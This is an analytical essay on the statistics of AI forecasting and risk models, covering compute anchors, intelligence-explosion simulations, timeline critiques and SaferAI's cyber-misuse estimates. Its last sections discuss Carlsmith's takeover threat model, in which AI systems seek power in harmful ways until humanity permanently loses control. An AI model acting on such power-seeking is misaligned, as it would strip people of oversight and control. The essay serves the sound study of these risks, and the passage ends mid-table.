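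In an online discussion of Karnofsky's reply, two participants argued over what an upper bound implies about the values below it. One reasoned that if 10⁴³ FLOP would be enough and 10²³ would not, there is a 50 percent chance, before considering other evidence, that 10³³ would be enough. This is a log-uniform distribution over twenty orders of magnitude, which gives a 20 percent chance that 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough. The participant considered this a good rule of thumb for unknown numbers in general, and added that computer scientists routinely find methods that need 10³⁰ operations instead of 10⁴⁰.

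The other participant replied that the compute needed to imitate evolution by brute force, which is an upper limit for that method, is little evidence of how much neural networks would need. They might produce human-level AI after a modest increase in size, or they might stop improving and never get there. On this view, most of the probability should go to the next few orders of magnitude of compute, and the rest to neural networks never reaching human level.

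The two views can produce quite different forecasts. Suppose the toy forecaster puts half the probability between 10²⁷ and 10³² and the other half beyond 10⁴¹. At the faster growth rate, the chance of transformative AI reaches 50 percent within about five years, compared with seven under the log-uniform distribution. But it is still 50 percent at fourteen years, by which time it has reached 100 percent under the log-uniform distribution.

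The objection seems right about the distribution's shape. A sound upper bound shows where the probability should end, but it does not make each factor of ten below it equally likely. The defender did say that nobody should rely on this consideration alone, and limited the rule to ranges that are not too extreme. For a number between 2 to the power 2¹⁰ and 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, the defender would guess a median near 2 to the power 2⁵⁰, far below the log-uniform's. That amounts to taking a second logarithm, as Lacki did for the frequency of intelligent life. If the forecaster did the same for the range from 10²³ to 10⁴³, the median would fall from 10³³ to about 3 × 10³¹, a difference of about three years at the slower growth rate.

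The exact ceiling matters less than the shape of the distribution. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt) estimates an upper bound from the sunlight that reached the Earth during evolution. It converts this energy into FLOP using the efficiency of the human body, which gives 2 × 10⁴⁰, and that of the brain, which gives 6 × 10⁴⁰. Lowering the toy forecast's ceiling from 10⁴¹ to 2 × 10⁴⁰ brings the median forward by only about four months at the faster rate.

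### Davidson's 2023 model

Cotra's forecast treats growth in compute as independent of AI's own abilities. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a model in which AI gradually takes over economic tasks, including AI research, and so speeds up its own development. A 2025 model looks more closely at the software part of this process. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson took Cotra's compute requirement as the point at which AI can do every job, and assumed that AI able to do 20 percent of jobs would need less.

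The model's Monte Carlo version draws parameters from distributions that express Davidson's beliefs. The median compute requirement is about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and the median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all cognitive tasks, is 2043. The resulting probability of AGI is 10 percent by early 2029 and 80 percent by 2070, and the 90th percentile is 2100 or later.

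The later dates are much more spread out than the earlier ones, partly because the original settings limit how much of the world's computing power can go into training AI. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* explains that physical compute would reach this limit around 2029 and then grow by only about 25 percent a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about a decade, so a high compute requirement delays AGI much more than it would if growth stayed fast.

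### What went wrong with the forecasts

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) revisits Cotra's forecast and concludes that a median in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. It attributes most of the error to growth in effective compute. The table compares the yearly growth assumed in the older forecasts with Epoch AI's later estimates. The expected figure for physical compute is 3.6 divided by 1.3.

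| | Expected | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7× improvement per year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on that goal directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier of AI than on easier ones such as matching the 2012 system.

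Cotra entered algorithmic progress as a single value. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites an earlier criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, that this made the model overconfident. It suggests that a distribution would have shown how much the forecast depended on this input. In the discussion of her draft, Cotra agreed that algorithmic progress should have a wide distribution.

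A distribution would have helped only if it had been wide enough. The halving times Cotra cites range from 13 to 36 months, which correspond to gains of 1.9× to 1.3× a year. A distribution with those endpoints would have given no probability to the 3× a year that Epoch AI later estimated.

Adding uncertainty around Cotra's central value, which was the larger problem, might not have changed the forecast much either. In the toy case, suppose effective compute is equally likely to grow by 1.8× or 7.2× a year, instead of by exactly 3.6×. Under the log-uniform requirement, the chance of transformative AI within five years stays at 20 percent. If the requirement instead follows a lognormal with a median of 10³⁴ and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, cut off below 10²⁷, the chance rises from 7 to 10 percent.

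### Did the anchors cancel out?

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the choice of anchors, which drew much of the early criticism, made little difference to the median. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors offset each other.

Cotra put 35 percent of her weight on anchors below the medium-horizon one and 35 percent on everything above it, including the possibility that no anchor is high enough, so the overall median falls near the middle of the medium-horizon distribution. She chose these weights by judgment, and different ones could have moved the forecast substantially. The medians of the short- and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take about 13 years to cross at 3.6× growth a year. By comparison, raising the growth rate from 3.6× to 10.7× a year cuts about 10 years from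 the time needed to cover the roughly twelve orders of magnitude between 2020's systems and the requirement.

The essay also argues that experience has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But Cotra's horizon is the time a system must act before it gets useful feedback in training, which can be much shorter than the tasks it later performs. She considered that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to longer ones. Success on long tasks after mostly short-horizon training would support the short-horizon anchor.

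### Has the method held up?

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* defends the general approach, arguing that more computing power drove much of AI's progress after 2020, that effective compute remained a useful measure, and that no new paradigm replaced the one Cotra studied. It also notes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when it uses Epoch AI's growth figures, in line with many current forecasts. On this account, correcting one or two inputs would have made a poor forecast very good.

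The growth figures do not produce that date alone, however. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which appears to be the source of the calculation, also lowers the compute requirement. It reports the effect of each change on the year when AI can automate the whole economy:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
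| Requirement lowered from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The update's forecast of about 2030 is an average over several scenarios, some of which assume that growth slows. Lowering the compute requirement affects the forecast slightly more than raising the growth rate, and the evidence for the lower requirement is weaker. The update assumes that AI systems from late 2024, with about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. It combines this with Davidson's estimate that going from 1 to 100 percent takes six more orders of magnitude of effective compute. According to the update, the 2.5 percent figure is hard to establish empirically, and a value of 0.25 or 15 percent would substantially change the forecast.

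The defence is therefore strongest for the method's projections of compute growth. Nobody has trained an AI system that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, so there is no observed compute requirement to compare with Cotra's distribution. Agreement with other forecasters is weaker evidence than such a comparison, especially if they are looking at the same trends.

### How fast are algorithms improving now?

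Forecasters still disagree about the rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates for large language models. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, or 2.8× progress a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3×, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4×. Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimated about 6× a year, with a range from 1× to 50×.

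The table shows how this range affects the toy forecast when the requirement is log-uniform from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ and physical compute grows 3.6× a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Median wait |
|---|---|
| 1× (none) | 12.6 years |
| 1.3× | 10.4 years |
| 3× | 6.8 years |
| 6× | 5.2 years |
| 50× | 3.1 years |

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute later developers need to match an existing system may fall 60× per year. A commenter objects that this result depends mainly on including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which are widely thought to have been trained with enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later developers could match such models with much less compute by using methods that already existed. Forecasting when the first transformative system will arrive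 requires the rate at which the best methods improve, and using the catch-up rate instead could make the forecast much too early.

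## A model of AI-driven software research

Algorithmic progress in these forecasts comes from human researchers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, examines what would happen if AI did all of that research. Better AI would do better research, which would produce still better AI. The paper's probabilities for how fast this loop would run depend on four input distributions.

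### The feedback loop

The simulation starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power then stays constant, so all further progress comes from software, which here means everything except computing power, including algorithms and training data. Software "doubles" when it improves enough to help as much as running twice as many copies of the AI.

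| Input | Meaning | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | Pace of software progress at the start, compared with 2020–2024 | 2 to 32 | Log-uniform |
| Returns, *r* | How many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles | 0.4 to 3.6 | Log-uniform |
| Parallel-labour exponent, *p* | How many times the pace doubles when the number of researchers suddenly doubles | 0.15 to 0.6 | Log-uniform |
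| Distance to limits | Years of progress, at the recent pace, before software can improve no further | 6 to 16 | Uniform |

Each run of the simulation works as follows:

1. Divide three months, the recent doubling time of software, by the initial speed-up. A speed-up of 8 gives a first doubling in about 11 days.
2. After each doubling, multiply the doubling time by 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)).
3. Lower *r* by a fixed amount, chosen so that *r* reaches zero at the limit.
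4. Repeat.

The formula in the second step comes from a standard model of economic growth. When software reaches a level *S*, the extra AI labour multiplies its growth rate by *S*^*p*. But improvements get harder to find, which divides the growth rate by *S*^β. The growth rate is therefore proportional to *S*^(*p* − β). Since *r* is defined as *p*/β, the exponent equals *p*(1 − 1/*r*). Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

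With every input at its median, *r* starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after about five months. Software is then improving about 30 percent faster than at the start, and the rate of improvement falls from there. The first year brings as much overall AI progress as a little over four years at the recent pace. Forethought assumes that software and growing computing power each supplied half of recent progress, so two years' worth of software progress counts as one year of overall progress.

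### How much the loop adds

Across all its runs, the model gives a 57 percent chance of at least three years of progress within one year and an 18 percent chance of at least ten.

The table compares these results with a much simpler calculation, in which software keeps its initial pace until it hits the limit. In that calculation, making three years of progress in one year requires a speed-up of at least 6, and making ten years of progress in one year requires at least 20.

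| Progress | Full model | No feedback, log-uniform speed-up | No feedback, uniform speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% | 87% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% | 47% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0 | 0 |

The 57 percent is almost the same as the figure without feedback. The loop moves some runs past three years and keeps others from getting there, and the two effects roughly cancel. This result therefore depends mostly on the range and shape chosen for the initial speed-up. The loop matters much more for the other three rows.

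Forethought based the speed-up range on several estimates. When asked directly, five researchers gave answers that imply software progress about 10 times as fast. Their separate estimates for each source of the speed-up imply 28 times. A calculation from interviews about working with less computing power gave 21, and a simple economic model gave 15. Forethought chose a lower median, 8, to be conservative, reasoning that weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

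That is a sensible reason to go lower, but it doesn't establish how much lower. If the range were centred on 15 and kept its width, it would run from 3.75 to 60, and the chance of a speed-up of at least 6 would rise from 60 to 83 percent.

### Does progress accelerate?

Progress accelerates at first if and only if *r* starts above 1. The probability of this is ln(3.6)/ln(9), or 58 percent, under a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, and 81 percent under a uniform distribution with the same endpoints.

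A third analyst could start from the equally natural quantity 1/*r*, the number of times research effort must double for software to double once. A uniform distribution over 1/*r* gives a probability of only 33 percent. The choice of scale usually matters little when a range covers less than one order of magnitude, as the range of *r* does, but it matters here because a threshold lies in the middle of the range.

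The endpoints are 1.2 divided by 3 and 1.2 multiplied by 3. Forethought reached 1.2 by adjusting an estimate from Epoch AI in a series of steps. For each step, the last column shows what the chance of acceleration would have been if Forethought had stopped there and applied the same factor of 3.

| Step | *r* | Chance that *r* exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 | 65% |
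| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | 97% |
| Developers also improve AI after its main training | 4 | 100% |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 | 100% |
| Researchers get no larger hardware to exploit | 1.7 | 74% |
| Returns fall before the simulation starts | 1.2 | 58% |

Some of these adjustments are based on evidence. For the second row, small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so the authors used 2. The fifth row compares two measurements of progress in image recognition, with doubling times of 9 and 16 months. The multiplier of 1.45 in the third row looks like a guess.

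The adjustments raise *r* by a factor of nearly three and then lower it by a factor of more than three, so the final value is close to the starting one only because large corrections offset each other. An error in any of them would carry through to the final value. The paper gives no derivation for the factor of 3 on either side, though this matters less for the chance of acceleration, which would be 63 percent with a factor of 2 and 54 percent with a factor of 10.

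A cross-check in the paper counts only gains in how efficiently the AI runs, leaving out gains in capability, and gives an *r* of 1 to 2. This is some support for a value above 1, but the cross-check starts from the same Epoch AI estimate, so it isn't independent of the result it checks.

### The ceiling

Forethought concludes that AI progress averaged over a year "won't be 30X faster absent a major paradigm shift". No run of the model could produce 30 years of progress in one year, whatever its other inputs, because the distance to limits never exceeds 16 years of progress. Ten years of progress in one year is possible only in the 60 percent of runs where the limit is more than ten years away.

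The published results fit this reading, because 18 percent of runs reach ten years of overall progress. No run could do so if a 16-year limit meant 16 years of software progress alone, which is worth only 8 years of overall progress.

The authors do argue for the ceiling. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so they treat a year of progress as one order of magnitude of training efficiency. Thirty years of progress without extra computing power would then require software to become 10³⁰ times as efficient. (The uniform distribution over years is therefore a log-uniform distribution over the efficiency gain, from 10⁶ to 10¹⁶.)

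To estimate how much improvement is possible, they first compared AI with people. They assumed that training the AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP and that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴, a gap of four orders of magnitude, which they widened to between two and six. They then listed ways in which learning could become more efficient than it is in people:

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
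| More training data | 10 to 100,000× |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10× |
| Better data | 3 to 300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100× |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10× |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30× |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10× |

Multiplying the low ends gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and the high ends about 14. The authors cut the high figure to 10 because it seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap. Adding the gap between AI and people gives the range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

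This cut has a large effect on the more dramatic outcomes. Without it, the range would be 6 to 20, and 71 percent of runs could reach ten years. Drawing each gain independently from its own log-uniform range would instead give a total that averages 13 orders of magnitude and exceeds 10 about 95 percent of the time. Independence is doubtful, since the authors suspect double counting, but a flat distribution between the two extreme totals is no better justified.

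In an online discussion of the paper, Davidson raised the top of the range from 16 to 22. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of at least ten years rose by roughly 10 percentage points.

Forethought also cites past efficiency gains. The efficiency of training an AI as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, rose by two orders of magnitude in three years, and Epoch AI did not find a much larger gain over any period. A reader pointed out that this measures how little computing power developers need to reproduce an old level of ability. The ceiling concerns how much ability they could get from a fixed amount of computing power, which may have more room to improve. Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument.

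### The objection of false precision

The paper calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, warns of "garbage in, garbage out", and advises readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. It also notes that computing power would probably keep growing, which would make progress faster than in the simulation.

One reader still thought that the paper's length, equations and Monte Carlo runs would make the forecast look better supported than it was. The reader asked why the estimated gain from better learning algorithms was 3 to 30 times and not 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits barely constrain the figure. Davidson replied that this estimate was especially ungrounded because it was meant to cover every improvement not listed elsewhere. He had asked people what gains were possible and how large they might be, and had others review the answers. He thought a critic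 could fairly use a much wider range and give more probability to very rapid progress.

He disagreed that the model should have been left out. He said its core is four lines of code, and that writing them down lets other people see what the assumptions imply and substitute their own. But he added warnings about guesswork and removed a claim that the paper would show "exactly" how big the explosion would be.

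Davidson is right that an explicit model is easier to criticize than an unexplained guess, and every recalculation above uses the ranges he published. But a reader who sees only the 18 percent figure can't tell that it depends on a decision to reduce 14 orders of magnitude to 10.

A variant of the model shows how much reasonable changes can move that number. It simulates AI taking over research gradually and starts earlier, so the authors centred *r* on 1.7 and moved the limits to between 9 and 19 years away. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year was 59 percent, almost the same as before, but the chance of at least ten years rose to 32 percent.

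### The AI Futures Project's timeline models

The AI Futures Project, a different group of forecasters, has tried to estimate when AI will be able to take over the programming part of this research. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which accompanied a widely read scenario about superhuman AI, forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

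The simpler of its two methods uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the AI completes with a given success rate, here 80 percent. The forecasters estimated how long the horizon must be for a superhuman coder, then projected when AI would reach it. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, put the required horizon at 10 years, while another, Nikola Jurkovic, put it at 1.5 months, which is 80 times shorter.

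The AI 2027 timelines simulation drew most uncertain inputs from lognormal distributions. The time for the horizon to double, for example, had a median of 4.5 months and an 80 percent range of 2.5 to 9 months. But *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) found that two important inputs were fixed. Every run started from a horizon of 15 minutes, and in the roughly 40 percent of runs with "superexponential" growth, each doubling took exactly 10 percent less time than the one before.

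The table shows why the second number matters. It gives the wait in months from a horizon of 15 minutes, assuming a first doubling time of 4.5 months and 167 working hours in a month. It leaves out the further acceleration the forecast adds for AI's help with research.

| Reduction per doubling | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 73 | Never |
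| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

With no reduction, the disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic makes a difference of more than two years. With a 10 percent reduction, it makes a difference of less than eight months, because the curve is already close to the date when it becomes infinite. That date depends only on the first doubling time and the reduction, so it would be the same even if AI's starting horizon were a nanosecond.

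The computational physicist titotal also showed that past data can't settle the shape of the curve. A superexponential curve and a gentler alternative fitted METR's measurements about equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

The forecasters' preferred method had a different problem. It started from the date when AI would match the best human score on a set of research tasks. In the write-up, a curve fitted to past scores gave an 80 percent range of early 2026 to early 2027 for this date, but the simulation used ranges that the forecasters had set by hand. Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031.

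Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the project, conceded several errors and paid titotal $500 for finding them. They agreed they should have explained the adjusted dates more clearly, but defended using judgment to adjust a fitted curve. They also defended including factors for which they had little data, arguing that leaving out an important factor is also an assumption. Lifland thought it plausible that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks would be much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks.

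This is a decent argument for some acceleration at very long horizons, but much weaker support for a 10 percent reduction that starts at 15 minutes. In his May 2025 update, Lifland partly accepted this by giving the reduction a distribution and letting the acceleration start later in some runs. According to titotal, the changes moved Lifland's forecasts back by about two years.

Forecasters who worked on the same project also reached different dates. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz gives medians of 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for his own group at FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

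The required horizon remains a matter of judgment. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of it from 3 years to 1 year. If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, that change brings his forecast date forward by about seven months. On the 2025 curve, where each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, it brings the date forward by less than two months.

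## Models of harm from AI

Some analysts try to estimate how much damage AI will do, usually by multiplying several uncertain quantities. In a hypothetical model of criminals who misuse an AI system, the expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success.

| Input | Range | Uniform mean | Log-uniform mean | Log-uniform median |
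|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 to 1,000 | 505 | 215 | 100 |
| Chance of success | 0.00001 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Harm per success | $1 million to $1 billion | $500 million | $145 million | $32 million |
| Product | | $12.6 billion | $340 million | $3.2 million |

Both means come from the same three ranges, so they differ by a factor of 37 only because of the choice of scale. The uniform version is hard to believe because it implies a 90 percent chance that more than 1 attempt in 100 succeeds.

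In the log-uniform version, the mean is about 107 times the median, which equals the product of the input medians because each input is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. The expected harm has only about a 10 percent chance of being above $340 million. A safeguard that stopped all the attacks for $100 million a year would be worth buying on either mean, but someone who multiplied three typical values would conclude that it costs more than it saves.

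### SaferAI's models of cyber attacks

SaferAI, a research organization, has built detailed models of this kind. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

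Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain how they get a distribution for each factor:

1. They estimate the factor for attackers who have no useful help from AI, using incident reports and other records.
2. They choose a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks for AI systems, and pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty.
3. For each task, they ask experts what the factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve that task but nothing harder. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.
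4. They fit a beta distribution to the answers if the factor is a probability. For other quantities they use a PERT distribution, which is a beta stretched over a range from *a* to *b*. If the most likely value is *m*, its mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6.
5. The computer picks one expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies them. It repeats this many times.

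The paper uses these curves because they are flexible and cannot produce impossible values. It mentions lognormal and gamma distributions as alternatives for costs, but leaves them out to keep the model simple.

The choice matters more than that suggests. In the scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies, where criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment, the starting estimate for the number of criminal groups has a 5th percentile of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a 95th percentile of 40. Several curves fit two of these three numbers:

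| Curve for the number of groups | Mean |
|---|---|
| PERT from 0 to 69, most likely value 10, 95th percentile 40 | 18 |
| Lognormal, median 10, 95th percentile 40 | 14 |
| Lognormal, 5th percentile 1, 95th percentile 40 | 12 |
| Log-uniform, same two percentiles | 12 |

Expected harm is proportional to the number of groups, so it is 50% higher in the top row than in the bottom row. In the second row, the best guess of 10 is also treated as a median. Murray and colleagues treat it as the most likely value, citing research that found experts tend to report the most likely value as their best guess.

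They also multiply the best guesses for this scenario as a rough check. Ten groups make 200 attempts each, 6.4 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs about $0.8 million, for a total of $102 million a year. But multiplying the most likely values gives neither the mean nor the median of the result, and Murray and colleagues warn against combining estimates this way. With PERT distributions, the means are about 18 groups and 260 attempts per group, and substituting just these two means raises the total to about $240 million.

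### How wide the results are

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect in the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. They also ran the model on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with those of the human experts.

The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The human experts' distribution was also so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts also disagreed most about those quantities.

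In two of the nine scenarios, the modelled expected harm is lower with AI. This is partly because the simulated experts predicted that the AI tools of 2025 would mislead attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the starting estimates, which lowered the means. Suppose a simulated expert raises the best guess for the number of groups from 10 to 12, but gives limits of 4 and 20. The PERT mean falls from 18 to 12, although the expert predicts that AI will attract more attackers. This fall comes from the shape of the distribution, so it isn't evidence that AI reduces risk.

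Murray and colleagues measured how far the distribution of total risk in SaferAI's models would shift if they knew one factor exactly. All four factors contributed to the uncertainty to a similar degree, so none stood out as the one to study first. In the invented misuse model, by contrast, an analyst would know to start with the chance of success, which accounts for 55 percent of the variance of the logarithm of the harm because its range is the widest.

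The results probably understate the most extreme losses, because a PERT distribution has an upper endpoint and the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, not about the worst attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their method paper that this probably makes the total too low when rare disasters account for much of the harm, and recommend modelling those disasters separately.

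The output is also easy to misread because it is a distribution for the expected harm per year, which can differ greatly from the harm in any particular year. At the median values of the misuse model, there are 100 attempts per year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. About 90 percent of years then have no successful attack, but a single success causes $32 million in harm, ten times the expected harm per year.

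There are still few models to compare these with. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop report from September 2026, describes a small number of publications as the field's foundation. It outlines two approaches, SaferAI's and a framework that uses a network of linked probabilities to set limits on acceptable risk.

### When the inputs move together

If the inputs of a product are independent, the mean of the product is the product of their means, whatever the shapes of their distributions. For two correlated inputs *X* and *Y*, the mean of *XY* is the product of their means plus their covariance, which is positive if they tend to be high together. The table applies this to the log-uniform misuse model.

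| Relationship between inputs | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts are high exactly when the chance of success is low | $3.2 million | $31 million |
| All independent | $3.2 million | $340 million |
| Attempts and chance of success rise together | $3.2 million | $1.0 billion |
| All three rise together | $3.2 million | $4.8 billion |

The median is the same in every row, while the mean varies by a factor of more than 150. The $100 million safeguard is worth buying in every row except the first.

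One reason to expect a positive correlation between the number of attempts and the chance of success is that more criminals will probably attempt an attack that is likely to work. Murray and colleagues make this point in their method paper but do not include the effect in their models. They do preserve the correlation between each expert's estimates by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time. Suppose one expert expects 10 attempts with a 1 percent chance of success, and another expects 100 attempts with a 10 percent chance. Keeping each expert's estimates together gives an average of about 5 successful attacks, while drawing the two numbers from separately chosen experts gives about 3. Similarly, sharing an unknown failure rate made a double failure more likely for the backup pumps in a nuclear plant.

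But the way analysts estimate the inputs can also create a negative correlation. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues had records suggesting 3 or 4 successful attacks per criminal per year, and almost no data on failed ones. In one calculation, they assumed that 10 percent of attempts succeed and worked backwards to 350 attempts a year for a group of ten. If they had assumed 5 percent, they would have calculated 700 attempts, and the number of successful attacks would still be 35. An error in the success rate would therefore cancel the resulting error in the number of attempts, so drawing the two independently exaggerates the uncertainty in the number of successful attacks.

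They settled on 200 attempts, giving more weight to an estimate of how many attacks a group has time for. With a 6.4 percent chance of success per attempt, that implies about 13 successful attacks per group, roughly a third of the number in the records. An analyst could avoid this mismatch by estimating the number of successful attacks directly, but the model would then show less about how AI helps.

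### "Dissolving" AI risk

Other models estimate the probability of a single catastrophe. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used six steps to estimate the risk that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He gave each step a probability, conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts with advanced abilities | 65% |
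| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in harmful, high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying single-number estimates for each step in the chain gives a risk of about 5 percent. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay published under the name Froolow, Bates argued that single numbers hide too much uncertainty. He replaced them with distributions built from survey answers and simulated the whole chain. His best estimate of the risk was 1.6 percent, and he concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. He warned that "means are misleading" when conditional probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

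A simpler chain shows how such a result can arise. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 30 or 90 percent, independently of the others. The mean for each step is 60 percent, so the mean risk for the chain is 0.6⁶, or 4.7 percent. The median is only 2.0 percent, and the risk has a 66 percent chance of being 2.0 percent or lower.

### Which number is the probability of a catastrophe?

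The probability that the catastrophe happens is the mean, 4.7 percent, just as it was for an accident next year, even though this chain probably has a risk of 2.0 percent or less. If 1,000 civilizations each faced such a chain, with their own draws for every step, about 47 would suffer the catastrophe. Anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the mean, even though our civilization faces the chain only once.

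Uncertainty about the steps has not lowered the risk either. Multiplying the six means without a simulation also gives 4.7 percent. An analysis that gets a much lower number must have used lower means, treated the steps as correlated, or summarized the results with something other than the mean.

Bates's 1.6 percent is a geometric mean, calculated by multiplying the values together and taking a root. In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, the essay's online forum version, one reader asked what could justify calculating a probability this way. Another replied that a geometric mean of odds is a good default, with exceptions, for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, and noted that the philosopher Toby Ord had objected to the idea.

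Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1 percent chance and another gives it 50 percent. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 9 percent, and the ordinary average is 25.5 percent. One can argue for the lower figure if the two have the same information and differ only in judgment. But if a single person thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 50 percent, the rules of probability give 25.5 percent. Survey answers contain both kinds of uncertainty, so Bates's figure is easier to defend as a way of pooling opinions than as a result of accounting for uncertainty.

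The geometric mean is also unaffected by correlation between steps. If the six steps in the simple chain are always high or low together, the probability of catastrophe rises from 4.7 to 27 percent. A one in five chance that they are correlated in this way raises it to 9 percent. The geometric mean is 2.0 percent in every case. Some correlation is plausible, because someone who thinks advanced AI is hard to control will probably give high answers at several of Carlsmith's steps. A simulation that draws each step from a different respondent removes this correlation.

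The essay's title alludes to Sandberg and colleagues' work on the Fermi paradox, but that comparison supports using the mean. They calculated the chance of an empty galaxy by averaging over all their simulated galaxies. The corresponding number for AI is the mean chance of catastrophe over all the simulated worlds.

### What the spread is useful for

Bates has a better argument for looking beyond the mean. He recommends that funders put more effort into finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, and the mean alone can't show whether that effort is worthwhile.

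In the misuse model with independent log-uniform inputs, the expected harm is $340 million a year, so the government should buy the $100 million safeguard. If it could first learn the true values of all three inputs, there is an 82 percent chance that it would find the expected harm to be below $100 million and could skip the safeguard. Its average cost, counting both the safeguard and the harm it chose to accept, would fall from $100 million to about $26 million a year. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $74 million a year for research that reveals those values. That research would be worth nothing if the government already knew that the expected harm was exactly $340 million.

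The two arguments are compatible. The mean determines whether to buy the safeguard today, and the spread determines how much to pay for research that might change that decision, provided the research is possible. Investigators can, at least in principle, count how many attacks succeed. Nobody can repeat the arrival of advanced AI to measure how often it ends badly, so useful research on that risk concerns individual steps, such as whether AI systems seek power under test conditions.

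### What the evidence constrains

For ordinary cybercrime, incident data constrain some inputs fairly well. The ransomware scenario shows how uneven the evidence is:

| Input | Available evidence | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
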